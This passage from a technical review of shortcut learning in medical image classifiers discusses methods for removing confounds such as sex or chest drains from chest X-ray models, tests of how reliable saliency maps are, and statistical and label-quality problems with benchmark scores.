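$$L = L_{\text{disease}} - \lambda\,L_{\text{sex}}$$

where λ sets how heavily training penalises traces of sex.

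Disentanglement gives sex a place of its own. The network's measurements are split into two parts, z₁ for predicting the disease and z₂ for predicting sex, and training penalises any statistical dependence between them. One measure of dependence is mutual information, which is zero only when knowing one part tells you nothing about the other. A method called MINE estimates it with a small extra network, T. This network scores true pairs, in which z₁ and z₂ come from the same film, and shuffled pairs, in which they come from different films. It learns to make the following quantity as large as possible:

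$$\text{mean of } T \text{ on true pairs} \;-\; \log\left(\text{mean of } e^{T} \text{ on shuffled pairs}\right)$$

If T can tell true pairs from shuffled ones, the two parts still share information, and the main network changes its measurements to reduce the quantity. MINE is slow because T needs many updates for each update of the main network. Distance correlation takes less computation. It measures whether films that are far apart in z₁ also tend to be far apart in z₂.

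### The 2026 benchmark

Müller and Berens compared these methods on three tasks. In each, a link between the label and a confound held for 95% of the training images. The first was a toy task with handwritten digits, in which the confound was the thickness of the pen stroke. The second was detecting effusion in CheXpert, with sex as the confound, as in the example above. The third was detecting drusen, which are deposits under the retina, in eye scans, where the team created the confound by filtering out a narrow band of fine detail. They tested each network on the original test images, a balanced set, and an inverted set in which 95% of the images had the combinations that were rare in training.

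The table shows results for the two medical tasks. The "sex recovered" column shows how often a simple program correctly identified a patient's sex from the measurements used to predict effusion. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The times are for the effusion task.

| Method | Effusion AUC, original | Effusion AUC, inverted | Drusen AUC, inverted | Sex recovered | Minutes to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
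| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversary | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 19 |
| Adversary + rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 61% | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 3 |
| MINE | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 52 |
| MINE + rebalancing | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 50% | 23 |
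| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% | 5 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy + rebalancing | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 60% | 1 |

On effusion, the only task here with a natural confound, rebalancing did as well as any other method. Its inverted AUC was 0.84 and varied by about 0.05 between training runs, so the two best methods' 0.85 is not a real improvement. On the eye scans, distance correlation with rebalancing did best, at 0.98. Rebalancing alone averaged 0.90, but with a standard deviation of 0.09 between runs, so the combination's main advantage may be more consistent results.

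Müller and Berens criticize rebalancing because the measurements still contain information about sex afterward. This is a weak objection, because rebalancing and MINE scored about the same when the link was reversed, even though the program recovered sex 67% of the time after rebalancing and 52% after MINE.

The adversary and distance correlation performed poorly on effusion until the team added rebalancing. A likely reason is that almost every training patient with an effusion was a man, so any measurement that revealed the effusion also revealed the patient's sex. Penalising traces of sex therefore also penalised evidence of disease. But the same conflict applied to MINE, which did well without rebalancing, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

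Maximum mean discrepancy has a more basic problem, because the benchmark uses it to compare the overall distribution of z₁ with that of z₂. Two identical copies have the same distribution, so a network could satisfy the penalty while storing the same information in both parts.

The remedies helped less when the link was weaker. On the digits, none gave a substantial gain until the link exceeded 85%, while on effusion several helped at 70% to 85%. A hospital whose data contain only a mild confound can expect a smaller improvement than the table shows.

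### Two confounds at once

Real datasets rarely have only one confound. *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) tied effusion to both sex and age in CheXpert and extended the mutual information method to handle them together. On test data with both links reversed, ordinary training gave 42.6% accuracy. An earlier version of the method, which handles one confound at a time and so left the other in place, raised this only to 51.0%. Rebalancing reached 70.3% and the new method 70.4%.

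The new method and rebalancing again performed about equally. Fay and colleagues argue that theirs is more efficient, because balancing two attributes in a similar experiment on brain scans enlarged the training set by 224%. That burden does grow with the number of attributes, because each added yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of combinations to fill.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

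Kina and Petersen left the network from their drain experiment unchanged and corrected its output. Suppose the disease is present in 75% of films with a drain and 25% of films without one, so the prior odds of disease are 3 to 1 and 1 to 3. Dividing each patient's odds by the prior odds of their group lowers a score of 0.75 to 0.50 for a patient with a drain, and raises a score of 0.50 to 0.75 for a patient without one. The patient without a drain now ranks higher. The published method applies the same idea by fitting a separate correction curve for each group on validation films.

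On films with a drain or a pneumothorax but not both, the correction raised the standard network's AUC from 0.23 to 0.73. On films with both or neither, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.73 because the drain no longer helped. The network had therefore learned something about the disease as well as the drain, although this was hidden in its uncorrected score. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data worked less well. But the correction requires a person or another program to record whether each new patient has a drain every time the model is used.

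### A teacher trained on clean films

Distillation trains one network to imitate another. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, first train a "teacher" on a small set of images without the confound. They freeze it and attach small classifiers to its intermediate layers. They then train a "student" network on the larger, confounded set. The student's loss combines the usual cross-entropy with a penalty for differing from the teacher's predictions at the output and at the intermediate layers.

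In one experiment, every CheXpert training film with a pneumothorax had a small square added, and no other training film did. On test films where squares were equally common in both classes, a network with ordinary training had an AUC of 0.53, the student 0.75, and a network trained without squares 0.76. A student that imitated only the teacher's final output reached 0.64, so imitating the intermediate layers mattered. The method worked less well when the shortcut was faint noise spread over the whole image. The student's sensitivity still differed by 38 percentage points between images with and without the noise.

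The teacher was trained on 20% of the original training data, all of it clean. The other methods that Boland and colleagues tested had no such data, so the comparison is uneven. A comparison with the teacher itself would be more useful, because a hospital with enough clean films to train a teacher could simply use the teacher, but the main results tables don't include one. For simple confounds, even slight contamination of the teacher's data did harm. The student was noticeably worse when 5% of the teacher's pneumothorax films had the noise or a square in a fixed place.

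### When nobody has recorded the confound

Rebalancing, adversarial training and disentanglement all require someone to identify the confound and record it for the training images. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee warned that a network may switch to another shortcut once developers remove the first. An experiment with a single planted confound cannot test whether this happens.

Newer methods try to reduce the labelling. *SpurCon* (2026) has an expert mark the confound on a few examples and predicts it for the rest, though the expert still has to know what to mark. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a language model to identify confounds instead. The method breaks the output of RAD-DINO, an image encoder, into 12,288 features and keeps the 120 that best separate CheXpert films with and without a pneumothorax. Without seeing any drain labels, the language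 model then rates how likely each feature is to be something other than evidence of the disease. This could reveal confounds that no hospital recorded, but a mistaken rating would lead the network to ignore a real sign.

### When disease and source coincide completely

If every patient with an effusion in the 1,000 films were a man and every other patient a woman, there would be no films of women with an effusion to show more often or weight more heavily. A rule that detects men would give the same answer on every training film as a rule that detects effusions, so the labels would not favour either rule. An adversary that removed all information about sex would have to remove the effusion too.

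This is why Boland and colleagues left the reweighting methods out of their tests with a complete link. Their student model could still learn because the teacher's clean films included the missing combinations. Jabbour and colleagues' pneumonia films played a similar role. A developer whose sick and healthy films come from different hospitals needs extra information of this kind, and the most reliable source is films of both sick and healthy patients from each hospital.

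### When the attribute carries clinical information

Some diseases really are more common in one group. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, show what it costs to make a network's measurements look the same in both. The network must then flag the same share of patients, q, in each group. If the true disease rates are π₀ and π₁, the error rate in each group is at least the gap between q and that group's rate, so

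$$e_0 + e_1 \ge |q-\pi_0| + |q-\pi_1| \ge |\pi_0-\pi_1|$$

For a disease that affects 10% of women and 30% of men, the two error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points, however good the images are.

A milder requirement is that the measurements look the same for sick men and sick women, and the same for healthy men and healthy women. The network can then flag more men if more men are ill. This requirement can still do harm by hiding a real difference in severity, for example if the sick men have more advanced disease than the sick women.

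Parikh and colleagues tested both requirements on CheXpert after discarding half of the women who had the disease. The AUC fell only from 0.84 to 0.83 for fluid in the lungs and from 0.85 to 0.84 for an enlarged heart. The predicted probabilities worsened more. For fluid in the lungs, the difference between the sexes in how far the average prediction missed the true rate rose from 0.01 to 0.10 under the stricter requirement and to 0.07 under the milder one. Neither requirement removed all information about sex, since a readout could still predict it with an AUC of about 0.6, down from 0.98. The team suspects that earlier studies found such methods helpful partly because the methods had not removed all of that information.

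The calculation against removing the shortcut applies only if disease rates really differ between the groups. If the difference exists only because of how someone assembled the dataset, matching the training rates is the error that Kina and Petersen set out to correct. The training films look the same in both cases, so before choosing a remedy, a developer has to use information from outside the dataset to find out why the disease is more common in one group.

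## Testing the attention maps of classifiers

An attention map seems to offer a quicker way to find a shortcut than editing films or planting markers. It is a coloured overlay, usually with red over the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to the model, and papers often call it a saliency map or heat map. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) noted in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* that many large vendors of chest X-ray software used such methods to show doctors where a finding was.

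### How a program draws the map

Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used methods, starts from the network's last layer of filters. In a DenseNet-121 given a 224-pixel image, each of the 1,024 filters there produces a feature map, a 7 by 7 grid of numbers that record how strongly the filter responded in each part of the image. The program calculates the gradient of the finding's score z with respect to each number, meaning how fast z would rise if that number rose slightly. It averages the gradients over the 49 cells to get one weight per feature map, then adds up the feature maps in proportion to their weights:

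$$w_k = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Here A^k_ij is the response of filter k in row i and column j, and M is the map. Taking the maximum with 0 drops the cells that count against the finding.

The program then stretches the grid over the image and smooths it. Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, or nearly 6 cm by 6 cm on an X-ray that shows an area 40 cm across. That is several times the width of a chest drain. The result is a soft-edged blob that looks more precise than the 49 numbers behind it. Each number also depends on pixels outside its own cell, because every layer of filters combines neighbouring measurements.

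Averaging the gradients can introduce another error. Suppose a filter responds equally in two cells, but only one of them affects the score. Grad-CAM still gives both cells the same value. This doesn't happen in a standard DenseNet, which uses only the average of each feature map, so the gradient is the same in every cell. For other networks, a variant called HiResCAM avoids the error by multiplying each cell by its own gradient.

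Integrated gradients gives a value to every pixel. The user chooses a baseline image b to represent the absence of any features, often a black one. The program blends from the baseline to the X-ray x in small steps, calculates at each step how the score responds to each pixel, and averages the results. It then multiplies that average by the pixel's difference from the baseline:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

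Integrated gradients averages gradients because scores can level off. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as one pixel's brightness goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1. At full brightness the plain gradient is 0, as if the pixel did not matter, but integrated gradients gives the pixel a value of 1. Over a whole image, these values add up to the difference between the X-ray's score and the baseline's.

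With a black baseline, a black pixel gets an importance of 0 no matter how the model uses it. Air looks black on an X-ray, and a pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, so the method can give almost no importance to the area a good model may be using.

### What a red patch could mean

Suppose a model reports a collapsed lung, and its map is red over the upper right chest, where a radiologist also sees the collapse. It is tempting to conclude that the model found the disease. That conclusion needs a yes to each of three questions:

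- Does the map track what the model used?
- Does the red patch fall on the abnormality?
- Was the abnormality what the model used there?

These questions concern faithfulness, localisation and grounding, and their answers can differ, as they do with chest drains. Doctors insert the drain where air has collected, so on many films the tube lies within the area of the collapse. If a model relies only on drains, a faithful map of such a film will be red over the drain and therefore over the collapse. The localisation is good, but the model has not used the disease to make its prediction.

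Grad-CAM cannot show which feature in a cell a model relied on, because it adds the filters' weighted responses together. Suppose that in one cell a filter for lung edges responds with 2 and a filter for tubing with 3. A model that weights them 0.5 and 1 gives the cell a value of 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 4, most of it from the tube. A model with weights of 2 and 0 also gives 4, all of it from the lung edge, so the cell is equally red in both maps.

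### Scrambling the model's weights

A faithful map has to depend on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether maps do by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output back to the input. Once every layer was randomized, the network retained nothing from training, so a map that still looked the same could not have been showing what the network had learned.

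Maps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as the gradient passes back through the network, did not change, and neither did maps that combined it with Grad-CAM. These unchanged maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained model. But *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) mentions a study in which ophthalmologists and optometrists rated guided backpropagation highly.

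After scrambling, many pixels in the integrated gradients map switched between counting for and against the answer, but a person could still make out the bird from the photograph. This is because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the picture shows through even when the gradients are random.

The team also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. Their integrated gradients maps still traced the shape of a handwritten digit, and the researchers warn that an analyst could mistake such maps for legitimate explanations.

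Arun and colleagues repeated the scrambling test with eight methods on chest X-rays, and the results differed.

| Method | Photographs and simple images (2018) | Pneumothorax X-rays (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | passed | failed |
| Grad-CAM | passed | passed |
| Guided backpropagation | failed | passed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | failed | passed |
| Integrated gradients | mixed | failed |

Part of the disagreement may come from the criterion for passing. Arun and colleagues counted a method as passing if its maps before and after scrambling were less alike than its maps of two different patients. X-rays of different chests look much more alike than photographs of different objects, so this standard may be easier to meet. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on the task. Almost any map of a picture of a single bird will highlight the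 bird, but when each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed too.

Grad-CAM is the only method in the table that passed both times. But passing shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way, so a map that passes could still mark the wrong place.

A stricter test of faithfulness is to cover the parts of the image that the map ranks highest and measure how far the model's score falls. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) applied such tests to seven methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout did best among the methods that draw a separate map for each diagnosis, but which of the two came first depended on how the researchers ran the test. The covered area itself may also cause part of the fall in score, the problem that Jain and colleagues measured.

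The same work warns against ranking maps that are specific to a diagnosis together with maps that are not. Some methods use only the transformer's attention weights, which set how much one image patch draws on another. These methods produce the same map of an image whichever diagnosis the user asks about, so the map cannot explain why the model chose cancer over a harmless lump.

### Maps against an average outline

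Arun and colleagues also tested localisation on 1,068 X-rays for pneumothorax and 1,486 for pneumonia. Radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax and drawn a box around each area of pneumonia. The team scored how well each map picked out the marked pixels by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a map that covers all of the marked area and nothing else.

They added a useful baseline that doesn't use the image but is scored in the same way. It was the average of all the outlines in the training and validation films, which only shows where the disease usually is.

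| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average outline, the same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which scores whole regions of an image instead of single pixels, beat the average outline. For pneumonia, the other seven maps were less accurate than that outline, which is the same for every image. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation located pneumonia no better with a trained network than with one whose weights had been scrambled.

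XRAI failed the scrambling test on both sets of X-rays, because its maps stayed similar after the network's weights were scrambled. Some of its lead over the other methods therefore probably comes from the way it divides up the image rather than from what the network learned.

Arun and colleagues tested repeatability by training one network design twice from different random starting points and comparing the two sets of maps on a scale where 1 means identical. On the pneumothorax films, XRAI scored 0.643 and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image, scored 0.176. Networks trained to outline the disease scored 0.976. A method that ignored the model would score 1, so high repeatability means little for a method that fails the scrambling test. Low repeatability is also hard to interpret, because two equally accurate networks may have learned to use different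 evidence. It is a problem for doctors either way, because retraining the software could change the explanation of the same diagnosis on the same film.

### CheXlocalize

Saporta and colleagues compared attention maps with outlines that two radiologists drew around ten findings on CheXpert's test images. Three other radiologists outlined the findings independently to show how well people agree. The team measured agreement in two ways. Intersection over union is the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside at least one. The hit rate is the share of cases in which the map's highest-valued point lies inside the radiologists' outline. The two measures can differ widely. In one example, a map for fluid around the lung had an intersection over union of only 0.078 but still scored a hit.

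The researchers tried seven methods and three network designs, averaging 30 networks each time. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best, but its hit rate was on average 29% lower than the radiologists', and its overlap was about a quarter lower. It did worst on small or irregular abnormalities. For lung lesions, such as nodules, its overlap was 76% lower. Its overlap was higher than the radiologists' for two findings, consolidation and atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), perhaps because people disagree about where those end.

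The result for tubes and other devices is the most relevant to shortcuts. The model detected them with an AUC of 0.969, but the hottest point of its Grad-CAM map lay on a device only about 36% of the time, compared with over 90% for the radiologists. Someone checking a pneumothorax model's maps for reliance on drains could therefore easily miss it.

Overlap also rose weakly with the model's confidence (a rank correlation of 0.285), so the maps were somewhat less reliable on uncertain cases, where a doctor might most want an explanation.

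Saporta and colleagues explain why a poor localisation score is hard to interpret. The model may be using something other than the disease, which the map shows accurately. Or the model may be sound and the map wrong, in which case a developer might discard a good model. Or both may be at fault. The score is the same in all three cases, so the team concludes that nobody should use such maps to judge whether a model uses the right part of the image. A good score is ambiguous too, as the example of the drain inside the collapsed lung shows.

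The problem persists in recent work. In *Beyond Classification*, Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a vision transformer that reliably classified breast ultrasound images. They scored each image patch by how closely the model's internal representation of it resembled the summary used for diagnosis. The highest-scoring patches often lay outside the lesion, whereas a ResNet-50's top region tended to be on it. They see this as a sign that transformers rely on background shortcuts.

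Another possible explanation is that a background patch in the last layer may hold information from the lesion, because a transformer's patches exchange information at every layer. A patch can also resemble the summary without influencing it. Hiding the lesion, and then an equal area of background, would be a more direct test.

Scans with many slices are even harder for attention maps. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist who did not know which method had made each map rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a network that reads three-dimensional scans. Of these, 37 highlighted the slice with the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core.

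### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts to test whether a map would reveal one that the person using it had not thought of. In one experiment, networks estimated children's age group from hand X-rays. The researchers added a hospital's tag, "MGH", to every training X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty.

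They then checked whether the network had learned the shortcut by adding the tag to films it had placed in other age groups and counting how often its answer changed to "pre-puberty". They classed a network as relying on the tag if the answer changed more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it changed less than 10% of the time for every planted feature.

The table gives similarity scores for four methods, where 1 means identical. The first two rows show similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag.

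| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that uses the tag, film with a tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network, film with a tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Maps of the two networks compared, film without a tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the network did not use it as when it did. In a parallel experiment with photographs of dogs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the one that used the tag (0.71). A bright tag on a map is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut, even when the user knows to look for it.

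The bottom row represents a user who has only films without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not warn this user. On their scale, scores of 0.35 to 0.39 mean that the two networks' maps looked fairly different. That is little help because the user has no normal network for comparison, and because Arun and colleagues found differences as large between two networks trained in the same way.

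Another planted shortcut was a slight blur of the background. The maps did not show it reliably, even when the researchers knew it was there. Real confounds can be similar. Zech and colleagues, for example, suspected that differences in image processing had helped their network recognise hospitals.

The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw only the classifier's predictions, and others also saw an explanation. In half of the study's conditions, participants were not warned about possible shortcuts.

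Without a warning, people who saw only predictions gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 4, and those who also saw SmoothGrad maps gave it 3. With a warning, the median with maps was still 3, so the maps did not lead people to reject the classifier in either case. Only TCAV explanations did, with a median of 2, and only after a warning. TCAV measures how much a concept such as "tag" affects the classifier's score, but someone has to name the concept first.

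The study did not test Grad-CAM, and it tested people judging dog breeds, not radiologists judging X-rays. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on that task. A developer would still have to recognise the shortcut in the explanation, which is easy if the shortcut is a hospital tag but hard if it is a blur.

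### Reassurance about one patient, or a lead for an experiment

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that explanations of this kind give doctors false reassurance about individual patients. Their article, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, says that a map shows at most which part of an image influenced the model. The doctor has to guess which feature there mattered, and will naturally assume it was the sign a doctor would have used. Ghassemi and her colleagues would rather doctors relied on thorough testing of the model.

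Defenders of attention maps usually argue that a developer who looks through many of them may notice something odd and then test it. This worked for DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, whose COVID-19 maps highlighted film markers and shoulders, which they then edited in the images. Saporta and colleagues write that maps have helped people develop and understand models but are not reliable enough to validate a single clinical decision.

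The tests support this division. The critics are right about individual patients, because even a faithful map can't distinguish a drain from the collapsed lung around it, and a doctor can't check whether the map is faithful. For a developer, a misleading map only wastes time on a failed experiment. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) advise starting with a suspected feature, collecting films that contain it, and drawing the map for the diagnosis whose score it might raise. Their maps also highlighted tags that the network ignored, so the developer should then remove or swap the feature and see whether the score changes.

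Finding nothing suspicious in attention maps is much weaker evidence than finding a shortcut. A developer who notices no shortcut in a thousand maps may have a good model, or one that uses a blur, a drain hidden under a red patch on the map, or a difference between scanners.

### Comparing maps across a whole dataset

One way around the unreliability of single maps is to combine thousands of them. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, developed a method called OSCAR for testing whether a model relies on a particular attribute, such as sex, and where in the image the relevant features are. It uses three networks:

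- the model under test, which predicts the disease
- a reference model, which predicts the disease after training on data in which it is equally common in both sexes
- a model that predicts the patient's sex

The program draws a map for each network on every test image, usually with Grad-CAM. It divides each map into regions and ranks them from most to least important. It then takes each region's median rank over all the images, which gives one list of ranks per network. Ranking removes differences in scale between maps, and the median smooths out much of the noise.

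If the test model uses sex as a shortcut, its list should resemble the sex model's. But the two could be alike just because all three networks concentrate on the middle of the chest. OSCAR therefore calculates a partial correlation, the similarity that remains after taking the reference model into account. With T, S and R for the test, sex and reference models, and r for the ordinary correlation between two lists, the partial correlation is

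$$\rho = \frac{r_{TS} - r_{TR}\,r_{SR}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TR}^2)(1-r_{SR}^2)}}$$

In an invented example, the test and sex models correlate at 0.8, and each correlates with the reference model at 0.6. Their partial correlation, controlling for the reference model, is 0.44/0.64, or 0.69. If the test and sex models correlated at only 0.36, the partial correlation would be 0, because their shared resemblance to the reference model would explain all of their correlation.

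Achara and colleagues tried this on CheXpert with 10,000 training films. All but 25 of the films with fluid around the lungs came from women, and all but 25 of the films without it came from men. The partial correlation was about 0.9 for a ResNet-50 and nearly 0.8 for another design. The correlation fell to around zero as the researchers increased the share of exceptions to 40% of the training films.

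A readout of the kind that Glocker and colleagues criticised would have missed this change. It recovered sex from the ResNet-50's measurements with an AUC of 0.924 when the link was strongest and 0.909 when the training data were balanced, so the networks contained almost the same information about sex even though their maps differed. In an experiment with photographs of faces, the correlations also stayed stable when the team retrained the networks from different starting points, whereas single maps often change.

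The correlation is still indirect evidence, since nobody changes the image or the model's use of sex. Its statistical significance is probably overstated too, because OSCAR calculates it by shuffling the regions as if they were independent. But a ResNet-50 produces only 49 Grad-CAM cells for a 224-pixel image, and the program divides the smoothed map into at least 64 regions, so neighbouring regions share much of the same information.

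OSCAR also requires someone to name the attribute, record it for each patient and assemble balanced data for the reference model. Anyone who has done this can look for the shortcut more simply by comparing accuracy between groups. The biased ResNet-50 was right for only 26% of patients in its worst group, which already shows that something is wrong.

OSCAR also tries to locate the shortcut, but on chest X-rays it found no clear location, because the regions that contributed to the correlation were spread over much of the film. The researchers suggest that the shadow of breast tissue, which covers a large area, may be partly responsible. They also used the location to try to correct the models, by reducing the influence of regions linked to the attribute and increasing that of regions linked to the task. In the experiment on faces, where the test model had learned to associate blond hair with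 women, accuracy in the ResNet-50's worst group rose from 21% to 75%. On the chest X-rays, it rose from 26% to 30% for the ResNet-50 and fell from 35% to 33% for the other network. The researchers attribute the X-ray results to the varying position of fluid, which means that no fixed set of regions separates the evidence of disease from the evidence of sex.

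## What a higher benchmark score establishes

Papers usually support a new classifier by reporting that it beat the previous best model on a benchmark, a public dataset with an agreed measure of performance. They seldom rely mainly on attention maps. A higher score shows that the new model is better at recognising the disease only if the gain is larger than chance would produce, the labels are right, the test patients are separate from the training patients, and the gain comes from evidence of disease.

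### Two percentage points on 500 images

Suppose an old model classifies 430 of 500 test images correctly (86%) and a new one 440 (88%). Another 500 images from the same hospitals would give slightly different figures. The standard error is the typical size of that variation, and for an accuracy p measured on n images it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points for the old model and 1.5 for the new one. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from 83% to 89% for the old model and from 85% to 91% for the new one. If each model had its own 500 images, the standard error of the difference would be 2.1 points, which is larger than the gain.

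Testing both models on the same images is better, because an image that is hard for both counts equally against each. Only the images on which exactly one model is right say anything about which is better. If the new model alone is right on b images and the old model alone on c, the gain is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The table shows three ways in which the same two scores could arise.

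| Both right | Only the old model right (c) | Only the new model right (b) | Standard error of the gain | Chance that the new model is no better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 370 | 60 | 70 | 2.3 points | 19% |
| 415 | 15 | 25 | 1.3 points | 6% |
| 425 | 5 | 15 | 0.9 points | 1% |

The last column uses a formula from *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025). It assumes that, before the test, either model is equally likely to be the better one, and it gives the probability that a Beta(b + 1, c + 1) variable is below one half. If a paper reports only the two scores, 86% and 88%, readers can't tell which row of the table applies.

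These calculations account only for chance differences in which images are in the test set. Training the same network again from a different starting point also changes the score. In Müller and Berens's effusion experiment, for example, the AUC after rebalancing varied by about 0.05 between runs.

### How many claimed improvements are probably real

Christodoulou and colleagues examined the 2023 papers from MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing. More than 80% of the classification papers claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% tested whether the difference was statistically significant. The median test set had 500 images, and the median gain in accuracy was one percentage point.

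For the 43 classification papers that gave enough detail, the team estimated the chance that the second-ranked method was really as good as the first. That chance exceeded 5% in 86% of the papers and 30% in 58% of them. The highest possible value is 50%, which would mean the result gave no reason to prefer either method.

These estimates depend on the share of images that both models got right, which the papers did not report. The team assumed 67%, the median in its own experiments on 12 other tasks. That is impossible for accurate models, since two models with accuracies of 86% and 88% must both be right on at least 74% of the images. In such cases the team used the nearest possible value, which amounts to assuming that the two models never misclassify the same image. Real models probably share many mistakes, so the team's 86% estimate is likely to be too high. The team repeated the analysis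 with an assumed overlap of 83%, but that is also impossible for models with accuracies of 93% and 94%.

The general conclusion holds despite this objection. On a test set of 500 images, a one-point gain means five more correct answers. Even if two models disagreed on only 15 images and the new one was right on 10 of them, there would be an 11% chance that it was no better. Christodoulou and colleagues calculate that establishing a one-point gain requires a test set at least eight times the usual size, or about 4,000 images.

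Confidence intervals would let readers judge this, and the US Food and Drug Administration requires them in applications to sell AI devices. But a small test set can make the interval unreliable. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of calculating intervals on 24 tasks and found that reliable intervals needed from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the task and the measure.

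Competitions give a more direct measurement of the noise. Kaggle, which hosts machine learning contests, scores each entry on a public test set and a private one. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, measured the noise in eight medical contests by the spread of the differences between the two scores. They compared it with the gap between the winner and an entry at the top 10% mark. In five contests the noise was larger than the gap. In a sixth, on outlining pneumothoraces, scores fell on the private set by more than the gap, a sign that entrants had fitted their models to the public set. Only in the remaining two did the winner clearly improve on the entry at the 10% mark.

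A popular benchmark has the same problem on a larger scale, because many teams test on the same images and the best score gets the most attention. Suppose 20 teams each build a model with a true accuracy of 86%. If the models' errors are independent, the best score on 500 images will be about 89% by chance alone. Shared errors would shrink this effect but not remove it.

### Labels that come from reports

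A large, statistically reliable gain in benchmark score may still come from predicting wrong labels better. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), the radiologist Oakden-Rayner looked at 50 ChestX-ray14 films for each label and judged whether the finding was visible. Oakden-Rayner did this once with a permissive rule that accepted anything that could plausibly be the finding, and once with a rule closer to clinical practice.

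| Label | Correct according to written reports | Visible, permissive rule | Visible, clinical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Atelectasis | 99% | 80% | 50% |
| Fluid around the lung | 93% | 74% | 70% |
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Emphysema | not tested | 14% | 10% |

The first column comes from Wang and colleagues, who checked their text-mining software against another collection of reports. The software read reports fairly well, so most of the gap must come from differences between what radiologists write and what the images show. Radiologists leave out findings the referring doctor already knows, and may write only that nothing has changed.

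The emphysema label has a different kind of error. Emphysema usually means damaged lung tissue, but 86% of the films with this label showed air under the skin, which doctors call subcutaneous emphysema. A model that learned to find air under the skin would score well on this label but be useless for detecting lung disease.

Although the pneumothorax labels look accurate, a model can match many of them through a shortcut, by detecting chest drains. About 80% of the positive films had a drain, and many of these showed no other sign of a collapsed lung, probably because the treatment had worked. On those films, the drain was the only visible feature that could lead a model to the expected answer. Among films without a drain, only 60% of the labels were correct.

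Errors like these are worse for a benchmark than random ones, because the training labels contain them too. Suppose a labelling program gets 10% of the test labels wrong. A model that read every image perfectly would score 90%, while one that had learned to reproduce half of the program's mistakes but was otherwise perfect would score 95%.

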